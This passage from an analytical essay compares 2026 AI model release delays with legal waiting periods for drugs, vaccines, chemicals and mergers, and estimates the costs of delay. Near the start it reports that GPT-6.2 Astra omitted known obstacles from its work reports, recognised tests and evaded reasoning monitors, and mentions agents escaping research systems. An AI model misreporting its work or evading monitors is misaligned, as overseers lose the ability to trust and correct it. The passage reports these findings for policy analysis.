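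The successor arrived on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported. In passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the complaints about GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

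GPT-6.1 may have been much worse on all of these, and OpenAI may have fixed most of the problem in seven weeks. Or OpenAI may have released a model nearly as flawed as the one it kept back. thezvi's quotations don't show which happened, because they compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6.1. A table with all three models' results on the same tests would show this.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, cites GPT-6.1 as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's standards. It also says that a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. These reviews would cover the stage at which most of the summer's incidents happened, and OpenAI would decide whether a model passes.

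### Which delays had a question to answer

The table lists the delays in order. Each length is the time from the announcement or order to the release or restart, except for the September pause, which uses OpenAI's own figure.

| Delay | Who decided | Length | Stated question | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About two months | Are safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse? | Totals of flaws found and repaired, with a few examples |
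| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | 19 days | None in the order, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's side of the dispute |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | None beyond a general concern about hacking | OpenAI's safety documents, nothing from the government's review |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 27 days | Is the model Critical, and do the safeguards hold? | Detailed test results, including work by outside evaluators |
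| September training pause | OpenAI | 11 days | Can agents escape the research systems? | A summary of the weaknesses and a public record of one flaw |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Never released | Does it meet OpenAI's alignment standards? | Descriptions of the failures |

As far as outsiders can tell, the two government delays only postponed access. The companies' own delays, which were meant to answer a question, led to repairs or changed a decision. This doesn't show that companies use the time better than governments, because officials may have classified what they learned, and a company that delays its own model has a strong interest in publishing something to show for it.

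The more informative difference is that OpenAI had decided what it needed to know to end its September pause, so testers could work on that directly. Nobody outside the government knew what would have ended the limits on GPT-5.6 sooner, so OpenAI couldn't speed up the process. De Mooy proposes that a review should end in one of a few set decisions, such as proceeding, proceeding with conditions, or waiting a limited time for more evidence, each with written reasons. Under this proposal, if time runs out, the release would go ahead by default unless officials invoke a specific legal power. That default would have ended the limits on GPT-5.6 on a known date, but it would also reward a developer for answering questions slowly.

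### What the cases can't settle

Nobody released the same model both with and without a delay, so it is unclear what the delays prevented. If no serious attack followed the release of GPT-6 Astra, the 27 days of extra safeguards may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. If attackers had had access to Mythos in April, they might have done great damage, or they might have needed months to learn to use it while defenders kept making repairs.

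Between July and September, OpenAI isolated its research systems, extended its monitoring, changed how it trained models and delayed a launch, while lawmakers and critics pressed the whole industry to slow down. If agents now escape less often, any of these could be the reason. The delay may have mattered mostly because it gave engineers permission to do work they would otherwise have had to fit in around a launch. That would be a real benefit, but test scores wouldn't show it.

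Companies delayed the models that already looked dangerous, so these cases probably overstate what a compulsory wait for every model would find. In the testing formula, such models have a higher probability of a defect. With a detection rate of 0.05 per day, raising that probability from 10% to 50% doubles the best wait from 32 days to 64. A legislator who based the waiting period for all models on GPT-6.1 would make most developers wait too long. Some delays may also be missing from the record, because a company that postpones a model for a month has no duty to disclose it.

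Most of what people know about the rest is what the companies chose to publish. That may improve a little, because on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to work inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months there and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

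Evaluators in that position could supply the missing comparison with little extra work by running a fixed set of tests on the day a delay begins, repeating them on the day it ends, and publishing both sets of results with a dated list of what changed in between. For Heron, they would publish results from the same tests on 1 March and 30 March. If the results were identical and the list were empty, an official could at least see that Larkspur had spent the month waiting.

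## Legal waiting times for drugs, vaccines, chemicals and mergers

There were few AI delays in 2026, and hardly any had a length set in advance. Officials who approve medicines, industrial chemicals and company mergers have worked under legal time limits for decades, so researchers can compare hundreds or thousands of their decisions. These limits also differ in what happens by default when they expire, and companies and officials have had a long time to adapt to each one.

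### How the American drug clock works

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States usually spends five to ten years testing it on people, then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in an application that can run to 100,000 pages. Until 1992 the agency had no effective deadline for reviewing applications. AIDS activists accused the FDA of killing people by delaying treatments, and Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which requires companies to pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers. In return, the agency promises to decide on 90% of applications by a target date. The target is six months for "priority" drugs, which could significantly improve on existing treatments, and ten months for others (twelve before 1997). The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved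 by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008).

If the FDA misses the target, the drug stays off the market. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that the agency is under pressure because it risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. An official who still has doubts on the last day can refuse the application in a "complete response letter" that lists its problems. The refusal counts as an on-time decision, and it is then up to the company to address the problems. Fierce Pharma's *FDA's CRLs reveal critical errors in AstraZeneca's Saphnelo data* describes a recent letter in which the FDA complained of "critical data quality issues" in a dataset for a lupus treatment.

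During those ten months, officials mostly read and question evidence the company has already collected. A longer drug review gives them more time to study that evidence but doesn't automatically add patients or months of treatment to the trials.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The best-known study of this clock is by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the target date with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before the date had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later boxed warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label. The estimates were very uncertain because companies rarely withdraw drugs. For withdrawals, the data were compatible with any ratio from 1.3 to 27.8.

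The FDA disputed the data almost immediately. Its staff couldn't reproduce the figures, and a deputy director of its drug centre argued that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the target date (Fierce Pharma, *On-deadline drug data disputed*). If so, the drugs approved "at other times" are a small and perhaps unusual group. Carpenter's team revised the analysis that summer and kept its conclusion (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). The FDA's own analysis found a somewhat higher rate of withdrawals but suggested that this could easily be due to chance. Doshi (2017), in *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals*, calls that analysis irreproducible and asks the FDA to repeat it with another decade of data.

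A 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and colleagues showed that review deadlines change when officials decide. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Approvals did not peak in the sixth month before the deadlines existed. In a sample of 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning.

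To separate the deadline's effect from differences between drugs, their model adjusted for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the number of drugs already approved for that disease, and the maker's record of earlier approvals. The model can't adjust for dangers that worried reviewers but weren't captured in the data. Reviewers probably argue longest over the most troubling applications, so a last-minute approval may be a sign of a risky drug rather than the cause of the risk. But Carpenter and colleagues do offer a plausible explanation of how haste could cause harm. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the deadline leaves less time for the last stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage the remaining risks.

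FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli write in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between drugs, and that the link disappears once both are corrected. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) then examined an internal FDA database of 219 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. Neither approval timing nor trial size predicted later safety problems, and they concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have seen these problems in the files. They had an interest in that conclusion, but they also had better records than outsiders. With only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings in the database, their analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

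*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), a study from outside the agency, also found a deadline effect. It followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, adjusting for the type of drug, the disease and any special approval route. Safety problems came to light 1.9 times as often in drugs approved near the deadline. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest, which is hard to explain if speed itself causes the problems. Reviewers probably finish quickly when an application raises few concerns. This explanation also fits the finding in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) that recent drugs whose reviews took more than 400 days needed a safety action sooner than others.

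The length of a review therefore partly reflects how much trouble the reviewers were having. At their strongest, I read Carpenter's results as suggesting that rushed final weeks could still make an approval worse, but the studies don't support the idea that each extra month of review makes a drug safer.

### Fast and slow eras

Among drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, found more serious adverse reactions to those reviewed faster. The analysis controlled for how many people took each drug, how ill they were, how novel the drug was and whether it was already on sale abroad. Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, studied a similar period with some of the same controls and found no association. Because the two studies covered largely the same drugs, their disagreement suggests that any effect of review speed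 was small or that the estimate depended heavily on the choice of model.

Grabowski found more serious events among novel drugs and among drugs that reached the United States soon after their first launch elsewhere. A drug that Europeans have taken for three years has a record of use that reviewers could not get from the file. The nearest equivalent for AI is a staged release.

Comparisons of drugs approved before and after the 1992 act are less useful because they can't isolate the effect of the review deadline. Over the same decades, companies developed different kinds of drugs and the FDA changed how it monitored them after approval. The findings also conflict. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between the two periods. A later *Health Affairs* study of 35 years of approvals suggested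 there was a difference. PharmaTimes reported that drugs approved since 1992 had a one in three chance of acquiring a boxed warning or leaving the market for safety reasons within 25 years.

### The December rush

Some of the strongest evidence that haste matters comes from deadlines not set by law. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea approve nearly 19% of their drugs in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Approvals also bunch at the end of each month. American officials approve more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian officials in the week before Lunar New Year. The agencies have different legal targets, so those can't explain why all of them hurry in December. Cohen and colleagues think that officials are trying to finish pending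 work.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them, but the difference remained when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for market size in the American data. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than those approved in other months.

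They also checked whether companies time their applications so that risky drugs come due in December. Drugs due in December were no more dangerous than the rest. This is evidence against such timing, but it also counts slightly against the theory, which predicts more safety problems among drugs due during the rush. Many reviews run past their first target date, so the effect may have been too diluted to detect.

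Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The estimate assumes that the extra reports reflect extra harm and leaves out patients who benefited from earlier access. One remedy they propose is a "holding tank", in which an agency would re-examine drugs approved in a busy period before they go on sale. Unlike a wait for every drug, this would delay only the drugs that officials probably approved in a hurry.

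### Quicker development and smaller trials

The FDA also has programmes that shorten the trials themselves. Under accelerated approval, a company can rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a drop in the amount of virus in the blood of patients with HIV, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Breakthrough designation, which began in 2012, gives a company intensive advice from senior FDA officials while it plans its trials.

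Drugs from these programmes tend to need more safety warnings later. Doshi discusses a study by Mostaghim and colleagues, who paired each expedited drug with an ordinary one from the same class, approved within three years of it. The expedited drugs had 48% more changes to the two most serious sections of their labels. Doshi says the FDA may have missed dangers in these drugs or watched them more closely, but sees little reason to believe the second explanation.

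Closer monitoring after approval matters in some cases. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs. These included 12 of the 13 drugs for which the FDA had made safety analysis part of the required follow-up studies, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have required those analyses for drugs it was already worried about, but people also find more problems when they are required to look.

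*Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs* (Zhu and Liu, 2022) grouped drugs by how many expedited programmes each had used, adjusting for the disease and the year of approval. Drugs that had used one programme had their first safety event later than ordinary drugs. Drugs that had used three or more had a first serious safety event at about four times the ordinary rate. The number of days the FDA spent on the review made no measurable difference. Only 44 of the 338 drugs had used three or more programmes, and they treat the most desperate illnesses, so this comparison can't fully separate the effects of the programmes from differences between patients either.

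*Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found that breakthrough designation cut development time by 23% without making drugs less safe. As an earlier working paper explains, the researchers used statistical matching to identify older drugs that would probably have qualified if the programme had existed, and others that wouldn't have. They then tested whether the gap between the two groups changed after 2012. They also counted adverse events per patient, because doctors may prescribe a "breakthrough" drug more widely. One of the four researchers worked at the FDA.

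The programme helped inexperienced companies most and led to simpler trials. Officials seem to have saved time by telling companies early what evidence they would need. An AI regulator could do the same by agreeing on tests with a developer while the model is still in training.

Smaller trials leave more unknown. For a sample of accelerated approvals, *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) reports a median of 164 patients and ten months in the main trials. By the rule of three, if none of 164 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to 1.8% of patients. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* (2026) compared first reports of cancer trials with later updates and found that the first reports systematically understate how much more harm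 the new drug does than the treatment it replaces. It suggests scheduling safety updates by how much treatment patients have had in total, not by the calendar.

### Two months for COVID-19 vaccines

In October 2020 the FDA told makers of COVID-19 vaccines what evidence it wanted before allowing emergency use, including at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half of the participants in the main trial. This is one of the few waiting times that officials based on how long harm takes to appear. Harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months would cover that period with a little to spare. The FDA also wanted to see whether protection outlasted the initial immune response, and whether vaccinated people who fell ill became unusually sick.

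During the wait, the companies did work they had to do anyway. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first results on 9 November, applied on 20 November once they had the follow-up data, and received authorisation on 11 December. The FDA also set the requirement for the median participant, so the last few recruits did not delay the application.

The Covid-19 vaccine trials were unusually large. Pfizer and BioNTech's had about 43,500 participants, Moderna's about 30,400 and Johnson & Johnson's about 43,800, and roughly half the participants in each trial received the vaccine. All three vaccines still turned out to have serious side effects that the trials hadn't established.

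Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a rare combination of blood clots and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. It usually began within about two weeks of the injection. American health agencies confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, a rate of about 3.2 cases for every million doses. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 21,900 people had about a 7% chance of producing even one case. Following the same people for a year instead of two months would have left that chance almost unchanged, because nearly all cases start in the first weeks. The company would have had to vaccinate about 930,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

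The trial did include one such case, a 25-year-old man who developed a clot in the brain in the autumn of 2020. The company paused the trial to investigate, but the investigators had no good reason to blame the vaccine for a single case. The company's vaccine looked like a more plausible cause the following spring, after European doctors had described the same condition in people who had received AstraZeneca's similar vaccine. The waiting period had ended by then, but the investigators had lacked comparable cases rather than time.

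Cases appeared quickly once the vaccine was in mass use. The FDA authorised it on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, after 6.8 million doses and six reported cases, the agencies recommended a pause, which lasted ten days. In the 45 days between authorisation and the pause, about 310 times as many people received the vaccine as in the trial.

Heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines was more common but affected mainly young men and boys, usually within a few days of the second dose. Among boys aged 12 to 15, American doctors reported about 71 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine. Pfizer's trial in that age group gave the vaccine to 1,131 children, about half of them boys, so Pfizer could expect 0.04 cases among them. Waiting longer would not have helped here either, because the company would have needed tens of thousands more boys, and a comparison group, since the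 illness also occurs in unvaccinated people.

A two-month wait can catch common reactions that take weeks to appear, and the rule did so. Protection against rare reactions depended on how fast doctors reported cases and how readily officials acted on them.

### New chemicals, before and after 2016

A company that wants to make a new industrial chemical in the United States must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. As passed in 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act allowed the company to start production after 90 days unless the agency acted. The EPA could extend the period to 180 days, or restrict the chemical while it waited for more information, but it had to justify either step.

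The company didn't have to test the chemical first, so the EPA often had little evidence to make a case with. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the EPA's estimate that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data. Officials mostly predicted a chemical's dangers from those of similar molecules. Of the 32,000 chemicals companies had notified it about by then, the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500. The other 89% went through without restrictions, but that figure doesn't separate the harmless chemicals from those the EPA knew too little about. A company with worrying results also had good reason not to test further.

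Congress changed the default in June 2016, requiring the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before the company can start. The EPA can find that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, that it does present one, or that the information is insufficient, in which case the agency has to impose restrictions. The law kept the 90-day deadline, but if the EPA misses it, the agency must refund the company's fee and continue the review.

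The EPA began to miss its 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals nearly every time. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews on time, partly because of poor workforce planning. Companies often agree to suspend the clock while they answer questions, because the EPA may otherwise issue an order restricting the chemical. The 90-day period can therefore end many months after a company submits its notice.

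Since the 2016 law, missing information about a new chemical has delayed the company instead of helping it. Companies therefore have a reason to send data early, but the EPA still needs enough toxicologists to read it. Comparing chemicals from before and after the law can't show how much safer this change made them, because the law also changed the standard of risk and widened the uses that officials have to consider. A chemical's effects on workers may also take decades to appear.

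### Thirty days for mergers

Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may complete the deal. This is close to the rule in Heron's story, and both allow a single extension. Before the 30 days end, either agency can extend the wait by sending a "second request" for documents and data. The wait then lasts until 30 days after both companies have supplied them, which usually takes months, so its length depends partly on how quickly the companies respond.

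In the 2022 fiscal year, companies reported about 3,150 deals, and the agencies sent second requests for 47 of them, or 1.5%. Nearly all the others were free to close when the first period ended. The agencies can also let harmless deals close early. For half a century, merger officials have screened every reported deal and held back only the doubtful ones, which is roughly the best policy under the testing formula.

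Merging companies can give officials more time than the law requires. A buyer who expects a second request can withdraw its notice and file again, which gives officials another 30 days to resolve their concerns without one. In serious investigations, companies often promise not to close for a further period after supplying everything requested, since a judge may disapprove of a company that closes while officials are still reviewing the material. Once the time runs out, the agencies have to persuade a court to stop the deal. They can also sue after it closes, but separating two merged companies is difficult.

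The best evidence on whether notice matters comes from 2001, when Congress raised the size above which companies had to report mergers. The economist Thomas Wollmann compared newly exempt mergers with those still covered. Investigations of the exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. This suggests that officials rarely looked for mergers that companies didn't have to report. Because the change removed the notice and the wait together, it can't show how much each contributed, or whether a 30-day wait is better than a 20-day one.

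Merger law also covers what companies do during the wait. A buyer that starts to run the other business early can face a fine of more than $50,000 a day, and in January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million over such a breach. A ban on using a new AI model for internal research would need similar policing, but breaches would be harder to detect. Customers may notice when a merger partner changes hands early, whereas nobody outside a laboratory would see a computing job run inside it.

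The table compares the defaults.

| Clock | Length | If time runs out | Reviews finished on time | What lengthens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 6 or 10 months | Drug stays off the market | 90% is the target | Refusal and a new application |
| New chemicals before 2016 | 90 days | Production may begin | Silence counted as clearance | An extension, or an order pending more data |
| New chemicals since 2016 | 90 days | Chemical stays off the market | Fewer than 10% | Suspensions while the company answers questions |
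| Mergers | 30 days | Deal may close | About 98% need no second request | A second request |

### What carries over to AI

The habits of officials probably carry over best to AI regulation. An AI agency with a small staff and several launches to review in the same month would be under the same pressure as a drug regulator in December, and AI companies like to launch before their conferences. The agency could re-examine decisions from its busiest weeks, or refuse to let several long reviews fall due at the same time.

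The two chemical laws show the risk of choosing a default without checking whether there are enough staff to do the reviews. OpenAI's blueprint, which would let a developer release a model if the federal evaluator missed its deadline, resembles the old law. A rule that blocked every model until an official made a positive finding would resemble the new one and, because evaluators are scarce, could produce the same queue. There are far fewer frontier models than new chemicals, though, so an agency could examine each one closely. It should still follow the example of merger officials and pass minor updates quickly.

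The findings on the length of drug reviews apply poorly to AI. Drug researchers specify the outcomes and patients for a trial in advance, and the FDA begins its review after years of such trials. AI evaluators are often still inventing their tests when the evaluation period begins, and anyone could use a general-purpose model. Extra weeks might therefore add a good deal to an AI evaluation, even though they add little to a completed drug file. The vaccine figures need adjusting as well. No company could have recruited 930,000 volunteers by the end of 2020, but a developer can run a model through a million tasks in days. The difficulty for the developer is making those tasks resemble real use, a problem Pfizer didn't have because it tested its vaccine on people.

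Unlike a drug's molecule, an AI model can also change after its release. A company can replace a hosted model for every user, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas a drug company can only warn doctors or stop selling the drug. But replacing a model also makes the evidence about its safety out of date. Downing and colleagues found that the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after a drug's approval. Evidence that arrives so late still applies only because the drug has not changed. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 after 75 days. Rare failures of one version may not appear before the next one replaces it, and nobody can assume that the new version has the same safety record.

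The proposal to schedule drug updates by total treatment would suit AI better than a fixed number of days. Suppose a regulator wants three million monitored tasks without a serious incident before Larkspur may widen access to Heron. That takes 300 days at 10,000 tasks a day, and three days at a million a day. Larkspur would have a reason to improve its monitoring, since unmonitored tasks wouldn't count. A month in which hardly anyone used the model would bring it little closer to a wider release.

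## What a delay costs and who bears it

In the testing formula, a wait stops being worthwhile when another day of testing saves less than c, the loss from another day of delay. The examples set c to 1 and counted everything else in days. Nobody has measured c for a frontier model, and c combines losses that fall on different people. The developer loses sales, a rival may overtake it, and a patient may get a treatment later. The developer's share depends mostly on how close its rivals are.

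### How far apart the developers are

The leading American AI companies are very close in capability. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on the general capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Claude Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Users notice changes in the ranking quickly. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the most-used model in Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. A company that waited 30 days to release a model could miss the entire period in which that model would have led.

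Chinese companies are further behind, and most estimates of the gap in months are fairly close. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch's average of about seven months and adds two more, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) scores about as well in hacking as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier.

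Comparisons of test scores look more alarming. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But a score gap doesn't translate into days, because on a test that every strong model nearly completes, two or three points can stand for months of work. The lowest estimate of the gap in time is two to three months, from an opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, which doesn't explain how the gap was measured.

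The table shows how much of a developer's lead one waiting period uses up if the developer makes no progress during it and its rivals carry on as usual.

| Lead over the rival | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 18% | 39% | 118% |
| 7 months | 7% | 14% | 42% |
| 9 months | 5% | 11% | 33% |

The first row also roughly fits American companies competing with one another. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, provides another yardstick. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates, a rival that kept working during a 14-day standstill would gain about 5% in software and 7% in cybersecurity. Over a 90-day standstill, it would gain about 34% and 51%.

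All these figures are upper limits, because none of the rules or proposals would make a company stand still.

### What Anthropic lost by waiting

Amodei, who called a six-week postponement of training "very substantial", has experience of delaying a release. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Claude came out in March 2023. In NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei describes the decision as "very commercially expensive", says it probably lost Anthropic the lead among consumers, and guesses that the world gained a few months.

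Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, from February to June. That period includes about two months before the public announcement. Amodei thinks the company gave up a good part of its lead of several months by waiting.

I think the Claude 1 case is stronger evidence of a lasting loss. ChatGPT was the first product of its kind that most people tried, and many of them stayed. Customers in 2026 choose among several similar models, so a company that arrives a month late can win some of them back.

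Sceptics point to the effect on Anthropic's business. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 ten days before listing its shares. The delays affected a training run that customers could not see and the general release of some newer models, which Anthropic was holding back until its misuse-detection tools improved. On 30 November, when Amodei confirmed the delay, the shares closed 15.9% higher, adding about $190 billion to the company's market value, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock report.

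The share price is weak evidence, though. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to them that day, so index funds had to buy the shares, and there were rumours of strong November sales. Investors had also known since October that the company was postponing training by more than a month. Current sales are no better evidence, because postponing a training run reduces sales only months later, when the resulting model would have been available.

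Revenue gives a rough ceiling on the cost of a wait that blocks sales. Anthropic took in about $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second. If all of that growth came from new models and a 90-day wait had delayed it by a quarter, third-quarter revenue would have been $5.4 billion lower. A 14-day wait would have reduced it by a little under $1 billion. Some of the growth surely came from new customers for old models, so the real losses would probably be smaller, unless many customers left permanently. Neither Anthropic's 14-day trial nor Amodei's legal proposal blocks sales, so neither would cause this loss directly.

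### When each model helps to build the next

Those two waits restrict research, and the delays can add up from one model to the next. Suppose a generation takes 45 days, and a company can't start on the next model until it may use the newest one. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 59 days, which is 31% longer. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, makes it 120 days, or 167% longer. The company would get through about eight generations a year with no wait, six with the shorter one and three with the longer one. A doubling time of seven months would become about nine months with the shorter wait and almost nineteen with the longer one.

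A rival seven months behind that kept up the old pace would catch up after about two and a half years of 14-day waits, or about eleven months of 75-day waits.

The 45 days are an assumption. The closest support is the 48 days between Anthropic's launches of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, but those belong to different product lines. The assumption that work stops during the wait is more doubtful, because researchers would prepare data, plan the next training run and use older models.

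METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the old speed, with about 80% of the gain due to AI. This gives some idea of how much researchers could get done without the newest model. If the old speed was 1 and the new one is 2, researchers with no AI help would still work at about 1.2, or 60% of today's speed. With the previous model to help them, they might reach 80%, though that figure is a guess.

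| Speed of work during the wait | Cycle with a 14-day wait | Cycle with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% longer | 167% longer |
| 60% (no AI help) | 12% longer | 67% longer |
| 80% (older models) | 6% longer | 25% longer |

In the last two rows, researchers can finish the next model before the 75-day wait ends. A longer wait would not change the cycle, as long as they didn't slow down.

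The exemption for safety work also reduces the loss a little, since some of that work has commercial value. Anthropic's six-week training delay let it move people to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times.

AI progress depends on more than AI's help with research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who now works at OpenAI, relays the criticism that Anthropic's gains seem to come from spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. Delaying the use of a model for research doesn't stop new chips from arriving. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

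If Naam is right, delaying research use costs little but protects against a smaller danger than the one Amodei fears. Both the cost and the benefit depend on how much the newest model adds to research. As models take over more of the work, the 60% will fall, the real cost will move towards the 167% in the first row, and the case for a delay will grow stronger.

### What the public gets later

In the essay that first called for slowing down, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the surgery may die too. People who are already ill lose the most from a long wait, whereas a catastrophe caused by haste would harm everyone.

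If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, a 90-day delay in curing it would mean about 25,000 more deaths. But holding back one model for 90 days would seldom delay a cure by that much, because testing a drug on people takes years whichever model suggested the molecule, and scientists can keep using the models they have. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that today's models could transform medicine without any successor. During the wait, the public loses whatever the new model would have added over the old one. The loss would be larger if every generation were delayed, because the delays would add up.

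Defenders of computer systems are a harder case, since they lose protection when they get a tool late. Those outside Project Glasswing had to wait for a model like Mythos. Counting from February, if open-weight models trail by six or seven months in hacking, attackers could download something comparable to Mythos by August or September. That would have left other defenders two or three months to prepare after the four-month hold. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, which would give defenders up to six months.

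Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites data showing that cyber incidents have stayed flat since the release of Fable 5, despite fears of more attacks. This could mean that the early repairs or Fable's safeguards worked, or that attackers were slower than expected and the delay kept a useful tool from small organisations for little gain.

### When waiting makes things less safe

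Someone can steal a model during its waiting period. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Thieves can also steal a model after its release, but by then outside researchers know something about what it can do, and defenders have had a chance to use it. A thief who takes it during the wait has a stronger model than the researchers or defenders have.

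The other danger is the company's own use of the model, as the AI Futures Project argues. A rule that delays only sales may even increase that use, because the computing power meant for customers would otherwise sit idle.

Customers could also turn to less carefully tested models. Switching models is easy on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* reports that seven of OpenRouter's ten most-used models were Chinese open-weight models by July 2026, and attributes this to price, not capability. Most of these users would therefore have switched with or without a waiting period. A wait before release also leaves customers with the model they already have, whereas the Fable 5 shutdown took away a model people were using and gave them a much stronger reason to leave.

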